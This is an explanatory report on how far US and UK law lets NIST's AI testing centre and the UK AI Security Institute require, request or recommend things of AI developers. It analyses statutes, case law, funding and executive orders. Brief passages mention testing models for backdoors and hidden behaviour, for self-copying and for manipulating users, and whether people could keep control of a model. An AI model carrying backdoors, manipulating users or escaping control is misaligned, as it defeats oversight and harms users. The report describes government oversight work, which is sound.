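# The legal powers of NIST and the UK AI Security Institute over AI developers

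## What are the two bodies, and what do "require", "request" and "recommend" mean in law?

Two government bodies lead the official testing of advanced AI models. One is a centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the science and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The other is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of a government department. Both examine private companies' models, in some cases before the public can use them. Neither is a regulator, because neither has a general power to make rules for developers or to punish a developer that ignores it.

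### What they test, for whom, and with what money

NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, chiefly helping with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. It also compares American models with those of rival states, and searches the foreign ones for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. It does much of this work for other parts of government, including the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. In 2026 the centre assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June as an open-weight model, meaning that Z.ai published the trained parameters and anyone, including the centre, could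 download, run and test it without asking permission.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) covers a wider range of subjects. Besides cyber misuse and the strength of developers' safeguards, it lists whether models behave as their makers intend, whether people could keep control of one that did not, and whether a model could copy itself or manipulate its users. AISI tests leading systems before and after launch, and its stated purpose is to inform the UK and allied governments. It also releases some of its testing software for free so that outside researchers can run similar evaluations.

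AISI is much larger than the American centre. In mid-2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing capacity. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the American centre for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). NIST's page on the centre gives no headcount, but if a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for roughly 40 people, not counting any staff NIST lends from its other units. Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would authorise $20 million a year, called even that figure "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million but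 withdrew it.

### The names

Both bodies date from 2023, and both have changed their names since, so older documents refer to the same organisations under other titles.

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay within NIST (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and by late November NIST was publishing under the name CAISSI. Little besides the vocabulary changed. NIST's current task list for CAISSI repeats the Commerce Department's list of June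 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Readers can take "SI" in NIST documents from this period to mean AI in the usual sense. The name may change again, since Obernolte's bill would call the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The centre's leadership has also been unstable. Chris Fall resigned as director in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the centre's acting head, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

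In Britain, the prime minister and the technology secretary announced a taskforce in April 2023, later called the Frontier AI Taskforce. That November it became the AI Safety Institute, whose founding document is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its priorities also changed, although Kyle said its work would not. The founding document had listed biased outputs among the institute's early testing priorities, but in the press release that carried Kyle's statement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. A minister could make this change in a speech because no Act of Parliament set the institute's purpose.

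In July 2026 the prime minister broke up AISI's parent department. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AISI "will move" to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. AISI's website still carried the old department's name at the end of November, when AISI's directors posted their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

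### Three ways to address a company

To *require* something is to impose a duty that the law enforces with a penalty or a court order. For example, a taxpayer who ignores a tax demand runs up penalties and interest, and the tax authority can go to court for the money.

To *request* something is to ask for access, information or action that the other side may lawfully refuse. Most government surveys are requests. Statisticians may contact a household several times, but the household can decline to answer without breaking the law.

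To *recommend* is to publish advice on good practice for anyone to follow, as a health department does when it issues a dietary guideline. The advice is not legally binding by itself.

The safer way to tell whether a document is a requirement, a request or a recommendation is to ask what the state may lawfully do to someone who refuses. The document's appearance is a poor guide. A census form looks like a survey, for example, but in both the US and the UK a person who refuses to complete it can be fined.

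Advice can also become binding when something else, such as a statute, requires people to follow it. American schools that take part in the federal lunch programme must serve meals in line with the national dietary guidelines because the statute on school lunches requires it. That statute gave the nutritionists who drafted the guidelines no authority over schools. Technical advice on AI can become binding in a similar way.

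News reports can also mislead, because "require" often refers to a duty on the agency, not the companies. Roll Call's list of bills that the House science committee approved in June 2026 includes one that would require NIST to set up a voluntary programme for tracking AI flaws. If the bill became law, NIST would have to run the programme, but developers could choose whether to join.

Both testing bodies use the language of request to describe their dealings with developers. CAISI's task is to establish "voluntary agreements" with them. The British founding document bases the institute's access to models on a pledge that leading companies had made to its predecessor, the taskforce, and says only that the government "will seek" the same for the institute. It also states that the institute is "not a regulator" and will not be responsible for release decisions, and that its evaluations are not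 a pass/fail test.

### Statutes, regulations, guidance and executive orders

A *statute* is a law passed by the legislature, called an Act of Congress in the United States and an Act of Parliament in the United Kingdom. Statutes can impose duties directly and can also give a minister or an agency the power to make more detailed rules.

That detail takes the form of *regulations*. An American agency normally publishes a draft rule, invites comments and then issues the final version. In Britain, ministers make secondary legislation under powers given to them by an Act. A regulation binds people much as a statute does, provided it stays within the powers given to its makers.

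*Guidance* is official advice about what to do or how to do it. On 24 November 2026 CAISSI asked for public comment on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, for instance in attempting something dangerous. The final version will be a statement of best practice, although the call for comments resembles the procedure for making a regulation. A developer that tests its models in some other way will not have broken any rule.

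An *executive order* is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. It binds private companies only where a statute allows it. For example, Executive Order 14434, the order behind CAISSI's new name, requires agencies to call AI "super intelligence". NASA must comply and is revising its communications, according to a note now attached to Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), but a private company may still write "AI". The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), though only Congress could put such a definition into a statute.

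### Compulsion needs a law behind it

In both countries, a public body can impose duties on private persons only if the law gives it the power to do so.

The usual American authority is *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1986. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates interstate telephone service, had told the states how to account for the wear of telephone equipment when setting prices for in-state calls. It argued that its policy of promoting competition would otherwise suffer. The Court held that a federal agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers power on it, and that the commission could not enlarge its own authority because it thought the result desirable. The case concerned an order to state regulators, not private firms, but courts apply the principle to agencies of every kind, so an agency that wants to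 give orders to an AI developer must find that power in the words of a statute.

Presidents face a similar limit. In 1952 President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful because neither an Act of Congress nor the Constitution authorised it.

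The English rule is much older. In 1610 ministers of James I asked the judge Sir Edward Coke whether the king could use a proclamation to ban new building in London and the making of starch from wheat. After conferring with other judges, Coke answered that the king had only the powers that the law of the land allowed, and could not create a new offence by proclamation. This opinion, the *Case of Proclamations*, is still good law, and the UK Supreme Court relied on it in 2019 when it ruled that a suspension of Parliament was unlawful.

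In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), the court applied the same reasoning to a search. In 1762 a secretary of state, Lord Halifax, had signed a warrant against John Entick, a writer whom the government suspected of sedition. Nathan Carrington and three other royal messengers spent four hours in Entick's house, broke open locks and took papers. Entick sued them for trespass and won. The government argued that such warrants were long-standing practice and that the state needed them. Lord Camden, the chief justice, rejected both arguments: "If it is law, it will be found in our books." Similarly, if a minister today demanded an AI company's internal records and had no statute to cite, the company could decline.

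An American agency needs authority from Congress even for everyday work that compels no one, and NIST has that authority by statute. British ministers can hire staff, sign contracts and publish reports under their common-law powers, without a specific Act, so the UK could set up AISI without legislating. Those powers also let a minister ask a company for something, as any private person could, but the company does not have to agree.

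### Five powers to look for

In practice, a developer needs to know which of five powers a public body holds. A body can test and publish without any power to compel, but the other three powers have little effect unless the law backs them.

1. The power to demand information. The body can order a developer to hand over documents, such as safety-test results or reports of incidents, and can have it penalised for refusing.

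2. The power to demand access, either to a company's premises or to the model itself. For AI the valuable kind is pre-deployment access, which lets government testers use a model before the developer releases it. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), praised the factory inspectorate of 1833 as a precedent for building expert institutions, and spoke of AISI's experts in the same speech. The comparison leaves out a legal difference: the Factory Act of that year entitled the inspectors to walk into any working mill, whether or not the owner liked it.

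3. The power to test. Once a body has lawful use of a model it can usually run whatever evaluations its budget allows, as the American centre did with GLM-5.2. For a model that its developer keeps closed, this power is worth only as much as the access that comes with it.

4. The power to publish what the tests found, including results that the developer would prefer to keep private. Governments publish reports all the time, but a confidentiality clause in an access agreement, or the law on trade secrets, can narrow what they may print.

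5. The power to stop a release, whether by forbidding it, delaying it or attaching conditions. Medicines regulators have this power over new drugs: a company that sells one without approval commits an offence, however good its own trial results are.

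## What does American law allow NIST to do?

NIST has statutory authority to measure, test, advise, sign contracts and publish. No statute on its general work or on AI lets it order a developer to hand over a model, answer questions or delay a release. Congress has given NIST compulsory powers in one other field, the investigation of building failures, and those provisions show how an American statute grants such powers.

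Most of the relevant law is in title 15 of the United States Code, the official collection of federal statutes arranged by subject. Lawyers cite the code by title and section, so "15 U.S.C. 272" means section 272 of title 15.

### The 1901 Act: a laboratory that worked on request

*An Act To establish the National Bureau of Standards* (1901) turned a small office of weights and measures into a national laboratory with 14 employees. The bureau was to keep the country's official standards of measurement, compare other people's standards with them, and test and calibrate instruments. It was also to determine the properties of materials when scientists or manufacturers could not get accurate figures elsewhere.

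Any American firm, university, city or private individual whose work depended on accurate measurement could request the bureau's services. The bureau charged a fee to everyone except the federal and state governments. The law did not require a thermometer maker, for example, to send its thermometers to the bureau.

One clause of the Act looks broader than the rest. It required the Secretary of the Treasury, whose department first housed the bureau, to make regulations about fees, how accurate submitted standards had to be, and "such other matters as he may deem necessary for carrying this Act into effect". The clause survives as 15 U.S.C. 277 in the *National Institute of Standards and Technology Act*, and it still names the Treasury, although the bureau moved to a commerce department in 1903. Anyone looking for an unstated power to make rules for AI companies would probably start with this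 clause.

Regulations under section 277 can go only as far as the Act they carry into effect, and that Act set up a testing service. The Supreme Court read a similar clause narrowly in *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006). The federal drug statute let the Attorney General make whatever rules he deemed necessary for carrying out his functions under it, and he had tried to stop doctors from prescribing lethal drugs under Oregon's assisted-suicide law. The Court held that the clause did not let him decide what counts as legitimate medicine, because Congress had never given him that function. By the same reasoning, section 277 would support a rule about how to submit an instrument for calibration, but not a rule that AI companies must submit their models.

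### What the verbs in section 272 permit

Congress renamed the National Bureau of Standards as NIST in August 1988, in a trade statute passed amid worries about foreign competition. The statute also gave the agency a new statement of purpose, now 15 U.S.C. § 271. NIST was to "enhance the competitiveness of American industry" while remaining the country's lead laboratory for measurement. Public safety appears in the section twice, both times as one of the things that depend on good measurement, but Congress did not make NIST responsible for protecting it.

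Section 272 of the U.S. Code establishes NIST as a "laboratory" within the Department of Commerce and sets out what it may do. It lists 13 functions and 32 activities, which range from selling reference materials to keeping scientific specimens. NIST's authority is limited to the actions described in these lists.

NIST may assist industry in developing technology and methods of measurement, but developers can decline the help. For example, a developer could ask NIST to help it find a better way to measure whether its model can write working malware.

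NIST may develop methods for testing "materials, mechanisms, structures, equipment, and systems". This is the function that best fits AI evaluation, since an AI model is a system in the ordinary sense. It lets NIST design a test but does not let it obtain a model without the owner's consent.

Comparing measurement standards, such as a factory's reference weights, was one of the bureau's original functions, and older accounts of the statute still list it. Congress removed the word "compare" in January 2017 and told NIST instead to "facilitate" the sharing of information about standards among federal agencies, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024). The change has little bearing on AI, because NIST never needed the old function to compare one company's product with another's.

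NIST coordinates the standards work of federal, state and local governments with that of private industry, so that they do not all write separate rules for the same thing. Although *coordinate* sounds the most like a power to give orders, StandardsPortal.org's *U.S. Standards System* explains that NIST has no control or oversight over other federal agencies in this work. The same clause is therefore very unlikely to give it authority over private companies.

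Three further powers matter for AI testing. NIST can publish technical data that is important to industry or the public and not available elsewhere. It can sign research agreements with companies, and since August 2022 these have included "other transactions", a flexible type of contract that avoids many of the usual federal purchasing rules. It can also certify measurement standards and measuring instruments, but nothing else, and section 272 does not prohibit the use of uncertified ones.

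Together these provisions let NIST test a model that a company agrees to lend it and, if the agreement allows, publish the results. Neither list includes a power to license, prohibit or order, and a company that refuses to cooperate faces no penalty. The only penalty clause in the first 17 sections of the NIST Act applies to NIST employees who take unauthorised payments from foreign governments.

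A determined Secretary of Commerce might rely on the words that introduce the list of functions, which authorise the Secretary, acting through NIST's director, "to take all actions necessary and appropriate to accomplish the purposes of this chapter". The Secretary could argue that if public safety depends on good measurement, demanding a dangerous model for testing is a necessary action.

The argument is weak because those purposes are mostly about helping companies, and courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency a power of great economic importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to read general words in the Clean Air Act as permission for the EPA to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. Compulsory testing of the leading AI models would probably meet the same objection.

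### The AI section and its six uses of "voluntary"

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 gave NIST a specific role in AI. It became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, and added section 278h-1, "Standards for artificial intelligence", to title 15 of the U.S. Code.

The section begins with NIST's mission, which requires it to advance collaborative frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI. The mission also requires NIST to support a framework for reducing the risks of deploying AI systems, technical standards for trustworthy AI systems, and standards for testing training data and applications for bias.

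A longer list covers what the director *may* do, including research on security, on resistance to attack and on "auditing mechanisms and benchmarks". Under that last item, the director may support research and voluntary standards on how to audit an AI system, but the section does not authorise NIST to audit anyone's system without consent.

The section also gives the director some firm instructions. The best known was to work with other public and private bodies to develop "a voluntary risk management framework" within two years and to update it periodically. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Congress also told NIST to produce guidance on data sharing and on documenting the datasets that developers use to train AI, and to take part in writing AI standards. The section's mandatory provisions either impose duties on NIST or its director or set out what the framework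 has to contain, and none applies to a developer.

"Voluntary" appears six times, but not always with the same force. Three uses are in the phrase "voluntary consensus standards", a term of art for standards that private bodies write through an open process. Such a standard can still become compulsory if a legislature or regulator adopts it. A fourth use describes the standards whose development the director may support.

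The other two matter more to a developer. One describes the risk framework, so a company can ignore the framework without breaking section 278h-1. The other describes arrangements for sharing data between industry, federally funded research centres and government agencies. For these arrangements, Congress told NIST to write guidance on how to "incentivize" companies to share information that the government might want.

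In August 2022 Congress gave NIST the added power to set up testbeds, which are controlled environments for trying out AI systems and can be used to examine how a system might fail or be attacked. NIST's AI testing centre does similar work, but it was created the following year and its legal basis is a separate matter. The director may build a testbed in coordination with the private sector. Like the older power to develop test methods, this power gives NIST no way to obtain the models.

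Congress authorised funding under this section only through fiscal 2025, rising from $64 million for fiscal 2021 to $93.7 million for the final year. An authorisation is a spending plan, and Congress must pass an appropriation to provide the money. NIST's mission has no expiry date, and Congress can keep paying for the work without renewing the plan, as it did when it appropriated money for the testing centre for fiscal 2026.

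### Where the label "non-regulatory" comes from

NIST usually describes itself as "a non-regulatory federal agency". The phrase appears on its *General Information* web page, archived in 2013, and in the profile it supplied for an international investment summit. Other organisations repeat the phrase, often as if it were NIST's legal status.

Congress did not use the word "non-regulatory" in section 271, 272 or 278h-1, which set out NIST's purposes, its functions and its AI work. It has written narrower disclaimers instead. The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014, for instance, provides that nothing in it gives any government agency regulatory authority. That disclaimer covers only the 2014 Act, so it would not stop a later Congress from giving NIST such authority in another statute, or cancel any authority that NIST already had.

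The label is still an accurate summary, but it has no legal force of its own, so NIST would not gain any power by deleting it from its website. A company that wanted to resist an order from NIST would ask which statute authorised the order, and quoting the website would add little to its case.

The main provisions governing NIST contain no clause that makes it non-regulatory, so Congress could give it a binding power over AI developers without first repealing one. NIST might resist such a power for practical reasons. Companies share information with NIST and lend it staff partly because it does not punish them, and they might tell it less if it could fine them.

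### The limits that Congress wrote for cybersecurity

Section 272(e) contains some of the most explicit restrictions on NIST. Congress added it in December 2014, ten months after NIST published a voluntary cybersecurity framework for critical infrastructure such as power grids, banks and water systems. Some companies feared that the framework would become regulation.

Under section 272(e), the director must consult the companies that own the infrastructure, look for an approach they can adopt voluntarily, and avoid conflict with existing regulations. The director may not require anyone to use a specific solution or technology product, or require that technology products "be designed, developed, or manufactured in a particular manner". NIST can therefore recommend that a water utility check the identity of everyone who logs in remotely, but it cannot make the utility buy one company's login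 system or tell that company how to build it.

No federal, state, tribal or local agency may use information that a company shares with NIST for this work "to regulate the activity of any entity". For example, if a water utility tells NIST about a weakness in the software that runs its pumps, a state regulator may not use NIST's copy of the report as the basis for a penalty. The utility must still report the weakness directly to the regulator if another rule requires it.

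An AI developer that lends NIST a model or hands over test results would not have the same protection in most cases. Both limits apply only to one of the 32 activities in section 272, the development of voluntary standards to "reduce cyber risks to critical infrastructure". Evaluating whether a model could help someone make a pathogen is plainly a different activity.

Results from tests of a model's hacking ability are harder to classify, because the protection depends on why the developer shared them. If the developer gave NIST the results to help with guidance for electricity companies, it would have a good argument that regulators could not use them. The argument would be much weaker if it shared the same results under a general agreement on model testing, so a careful developer would want the purpose in writing.

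The gap makes little difference to NIST's ability to give orders, because NIST cannot dictate the design of an AI model whether or not section 272(e) applies. The missing protection for information has more practical effect. NIST could pass a developer's test results to an agency with enforcement powers, unless the testing agreement or another law, such as trade secret law, prevents it.

When Congress wrote the AI section, 278h-1, in 2020, it reused only part of the 2014 wording. It kept the rule that the AI Risk Management Framework may not "prescribe or otherwise require" specific technology products or services. It left out the ban on dictating how companies design their products and the rule that keeps shared information away from regulators.

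### After a building failure, NIST can compel evidence

The label "non-regulatory" fits NIST least well after a disaster. Engineers studying the 2001 collapse of the World Trade Center had trouble getting the towers' plans, and scrap dealers recycled much of the steel before anyone could examine it. Congress responded with the *National Construction Safety Team Act* (2002), which lets NIST's director send a team to investigate a building failure that killed a substantial number of people or could easily have done so.

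The detailed rules are in part 270 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *National Construction Safety Teams* (2003). NIST expected to send a team about once a year or less. By the end of 2021 it had opened five investigations under the Act. The fifth was into the June 2021 collapse of Champlain Towers South, a block of flats in Florida, which killed 98 people.

A team normally collects evidence in five steps:

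1. *Voluntary submission.* Once the director has sent a team, NIST encourages members of the public to come forward with relevant evidence.

2. *Written request.* The lead investigator may ask any person for testimony, documents or physical evidence, and does not need the director's approval to do so. A request for documents must describe what the team wants and name a time and place for producing it.

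3. *Negotiation.* If the recipient has a problem with the request, the lead investigator may try to settle it by discussion.

4. *Subpoena.* If the talks fail, the director may sign a subpoena, a formal order to testify or produce evidence. The Commerce Department's general counsel must agree. The director considers whether the investigation requires the evidence, whether it is relevant, whether NIST already has it, and whether the subpoena describes it specifically enough.

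5. *Court action.* If the recipient disobeys, the Attorney General may sue in a federal district court. Under section 7304 of the U.S. Code, the court may punish a person who defies its order to comply with the subpoena as being in contempt of court.

A person can lawfully refuse at any of the first three steps. The subpoena creates a legal duty, but NIST cannot fine anyone who ignores it, and a person can be punished only for also disobeying a judge. The lead investigator can go straight to a subpoena by showing in writing "urgent and compelling reasons" to fear that evidence may be destroyed or a witness may become unavailable.

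The rules on entering property are similar. Team members receive written authority to enter and inspect the disaster site. For other places, such as a warehouse of salvaged beams or an architect's office, the team normally asks permission first. If the owner says no, the director can issue a notice of inspection authority. If the owner still refuses, the Justice Department can seek a warrant. Once inside, the team may inspect records, test materials and take them away.

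These powers are limited to finding out what happened. Under a section of the U.S. Code headed *Construction* (2021), the Act gives NIST no authority "to require the adoption of building standards, codes, or practices". A team can recommend stronger fire doors, but private organisations write the model building codes, and state and local governments decide whether to adopt them. NIST's own rules describe its recommendations as one of many factors that the code writers consider, and leave it to other authorities to decide whether anyone broke the law.

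The Act could apply to an AI company in one unusual case. Under NIST's rules, a building failure can involve the ventilation, fire protection or control system as well as the structure. Suppose an AI system controlled the ventilation in a tower, and a fire there killed dozens of people because the system spread the smoke. A NIST team could request the developer's design records and test results, and the director could subpoena them if the developer refused. But this power would cover only evidence relevant to the building's failure, so NIST could not use the investigation to examine the developer's other models.

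### Federal Information Processing Standards

Federal Information Processing Standards are rules for government computer systems, and many are compulsory. One, FIPS 140-3, sets security requirements for the hardware and software that encrypt sensitive federal data. Companies that want to sell encryption products to federal agencies therefore pay laboratories to test the products against this standard.

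NIST writes these standards but does not make them binding. The U.S. Code's *Computer standards program* section requires NIST to develop a standard, take public comment, submit the standard to the Secretary of Commerce, and recommend how far it should be compulsory. The Secretary then has six months to decide.

The Secretary's role is set out in title 40 of the code, under *Responsibilities for Federal information systems standards*. Minimum information security requirements must be compulsory, and the Secretary can make other standards binding when necessary for the efficiency or security of federal systems. The president may reject or change any of these standards but may not delegate that decision. These rules do not cover national security systems. Until 2022, the director of the White House budget office was responsible for issuing information security standards. Congress then gave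 that task to the Secretary rather than NIST.

The standards cover systems that federal agencies use or operate, and systems that contractors and other organisations operate for them. An AI company that ran a chatbot for the tax authority would have to meet the compulsory standards for that system, but not for its public chatbot. The company could avoid the standards altogether by turning down government work.

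This scheme does not exclude AI, so the Secretary could probably prescribe a security standard for AI systems that agencies use, such as one requiring them to resist hidden instructions in the documents they read. The standard could not require a specific product, and it would have to serve the efficiency or security of federal systems. The Secretary could not use this power to decide which models a company may release to the public.

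Since August 2022, Congress has required the standards and guidelines that NIST writes for federal agencies to include performance standards for "high risk biometric identification systems, including facial recognition systems". The provision places no duty on a company that sells facial recognition software to shops.

### What Congress's silence on AI means

When Congress gave NIST the power to compel evidence in the 2002 Act, it specified who signs a subpoena, who goes to court to enforce it, and what punishment the court can impose. The AI section that Congress wrote for NIST 18 years later has no such provisions.

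When Congress grants a power in one provision and omits it from another, courts often treat the omission as deliberate. That inference is strongest when both provisions are in the same Act, and weaker when different Congresses passed them in separate Acts for different reasons. Perhaps nobody working on the AI section considered subpoenas. Either way, NIST has no power to compel developers, because Congress did not grant one.

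NIST can hold compulsory powers and still do scientific work, so a conflict between the two does not explain why the law gives it no such powers over AI developers. NIST has been able to subpoena evidence about collapsed buildings since 2002, and it has remained a laboratory that does not write building codes. Congress could similarly let NIST demand evidence after a serious AI accident without letting it decide which models companies may sell.

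Recent bills also suggest that current law requires little. In 2026 Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in the U.S. House, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The bill would be largely unnecessary if agencies already had a general statutory duty to use the framework, and its title covers only the government's own use of AI. A U.S. Senate draft on Senator Marsha Blackburn's website goes further. The part on AI risk includes a section headed "Obligation to participate; enforcement and penalties", a heading with no counterpart in section 278h-1, followed by a section on an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program".

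## Where does NIST's AI testing centre get its authority?

No Act of Congress appears to establish CAISI. The centre carries out functions that Congress gave to NIST as a whole. The Commerce Secretary decides its structure and tasks, and Congress funds it one year at a time. This arrangement let the Biden administration set up the centre without new legislation, and let the White House take a growing part in running it in 2026 without asking Congress.

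### An office that a Secretary created

The Commerce Department created the original institute at President Biden's direction, as Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). NIST cites no statute on its page about the centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre's responsibilities as "not currently codified", meaning Congress has not written them into law.

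Bills from 2026 are better evidence that no earlier appropriations or defence act established the centre. H.R. 8516, whose text is on the tracking site Bill Sponsor, would add a section on the centre to the 2020 AI law, and the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would also establish a centre by statute. The sponsors would have had little reason to propose this if an earlier act had already done it. Congress usually passes a defence authorisation act each December and often attaches unrelated provisions, as it did with NIST's AI section. The act for fiscal 2027 is therefore the first place to look for a change.

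A Secretary can set up an office without a new law. Under 5 U.S.C. 301, the head of a department can make rules for distributing its work among its staff. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court called this provision a "housekeeping statute". It covers how an agency organises itself and gives no power to make rules that bind outsiders.

CAISI gets its authority from NIST. Its staff can design tests, sign agreements with companies and publish data because NIST can do those things. NIST had these powers before it set up CAISI and would keep them if CAISI closed.

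ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls CAISI "an independent division of the Commerce Department". The centre may once have worked independently, but no known statute protects its independence. The Commerce Secretary can change its tasks, as Howard Lutnick did in a press statement in June 2025.

### Money for one year at a time

Congress has come closest to recognising the centre in the documents that accompany its spending laws. For fiscal 2026, the joint explanatory statement set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research but only a maximum, of $10 million, for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service. NIST could therefore have spent nothing on the centre and still complied with the statement. The centre's share of NIST's total funding of $1.85 billion was at most about half of one per cent.

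An explanatory statement guides an agency but is not law. The spending bill, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), has a section on the statement, but such a section does not normally make the statement's figures legally binding.

The Supreme Court considered a similar case in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). Families sued the Indian Health Service after it closed a programme for disabled children in the Southwest to use the money elsewhere. Congress had discussed the programme in committee papers but never named it in an appropriations act. The Court held that an agency with a lump sum may decide how to divide it, and that judges could not review the choice. If Congress funds CAISI only as part of NIST's lump sum, a Secretary who closed it would have a strong defence in court.

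Politics makes that less likely, because the committees that write these statements also write the next year's budget. Spending acts for the Commerce Department also usually require the department to give those committees 15 days' notice before it spends money on reorganising or renaming an office or relocating its staff. The committees can object, but the clause gives them no veto.

Transformer put the centre's funding for 2026 at about $15 million. That included half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems.

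### How an executive order can reach a company

A president can tell agency heads how to use the discretion that statutes give them, set deadlines and choose which agency leads. If an agency already has power over companies, the president can tell it to use that power.

A reader can check whether an order on AI affects developers by looking for the word "shall", seeing which official must act, and then looking for a statute that lets that official impose a duty on a company. President Biden's main order on AI relied on such a statute, but President Trump's order of June 2026 does not use one against developers.

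### Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Citing the Defense Production Act as authority, he told the Commerce Secretary to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could direct industry towards military needs. One provision, 50 U.S.C. 4555, lets the president collect information from companies by regulation, subpoena or inspection, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

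The duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The lower threshold reflected a worry that a fairly small model could help someone design a pathogen. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

A developer above the threshold had to report:

- its training activities, and how it protected them against theft and sabotage
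- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do.

NIST's role was to write guidance on red-teaming, and Biden gave it no power of its own to demand developers' test results. Developers had to report those results to the Commerce Department, but they did not have to give the government access to their models or wait for approval before releasing them.

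The department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, took charge of the details. It was a natural choice because it already ran compulsory surveys of industry under the same Act. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had begun to compel reports. In September the bureau proposed a permanent rule, which would have required companies to notify it every quarter of large training runs and computing clusters, then answer its questions. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

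The bureau never finished the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

No court decided whether the Act could support the reporting duty. Critics said Biden was using a law about military supply to supervise commercial software. The government could answer that the armed forces will depend on commercial AI and need to know whether it is reliable and secure. The government probably had the better argument, because the Act's power to collect information is broad and reporting is a modest burden. It would have had a much weaker case for using that power to stop a release.

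Trump's revocation of Biden's order cancelled the instruction but did not change the Defense Production Act. A later president could give the same instruction if the Act's information power was in force at the time, but most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. The testing centre also survived the revocation, because Biden's order had not created it and its staff could keep testing under NIST's own statute.

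### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026, and it appeared in the Federal Register three days later. The order places no duty on developers, because every "shall" that requires action applies to a federal official or body.

Section 2 is mostly about defending government computers, and it sets 30-day deadlines for most tasks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to issue "Binding Operational Directives", which bind only civilian federal agencies. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, in "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse.

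Section 3 deals with new models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to do two things. The first was to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The second was to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a developer "would be able to":

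1. ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
2. give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
3. help the government choose those partners, which would get early access so that they could strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. If a developer plans to give a group of banks early access on 31 March and to launch publicly in June, government testers could have the model from 1 March. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

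Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits how officials can interpret section 3, but it does not remove their powers under other laws. By early July 2026, the administration had made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls, which do not depend on this order.

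Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI for hacking and related crimes. Those offences were already in the criminal code, so the section gives developers no new duty either.

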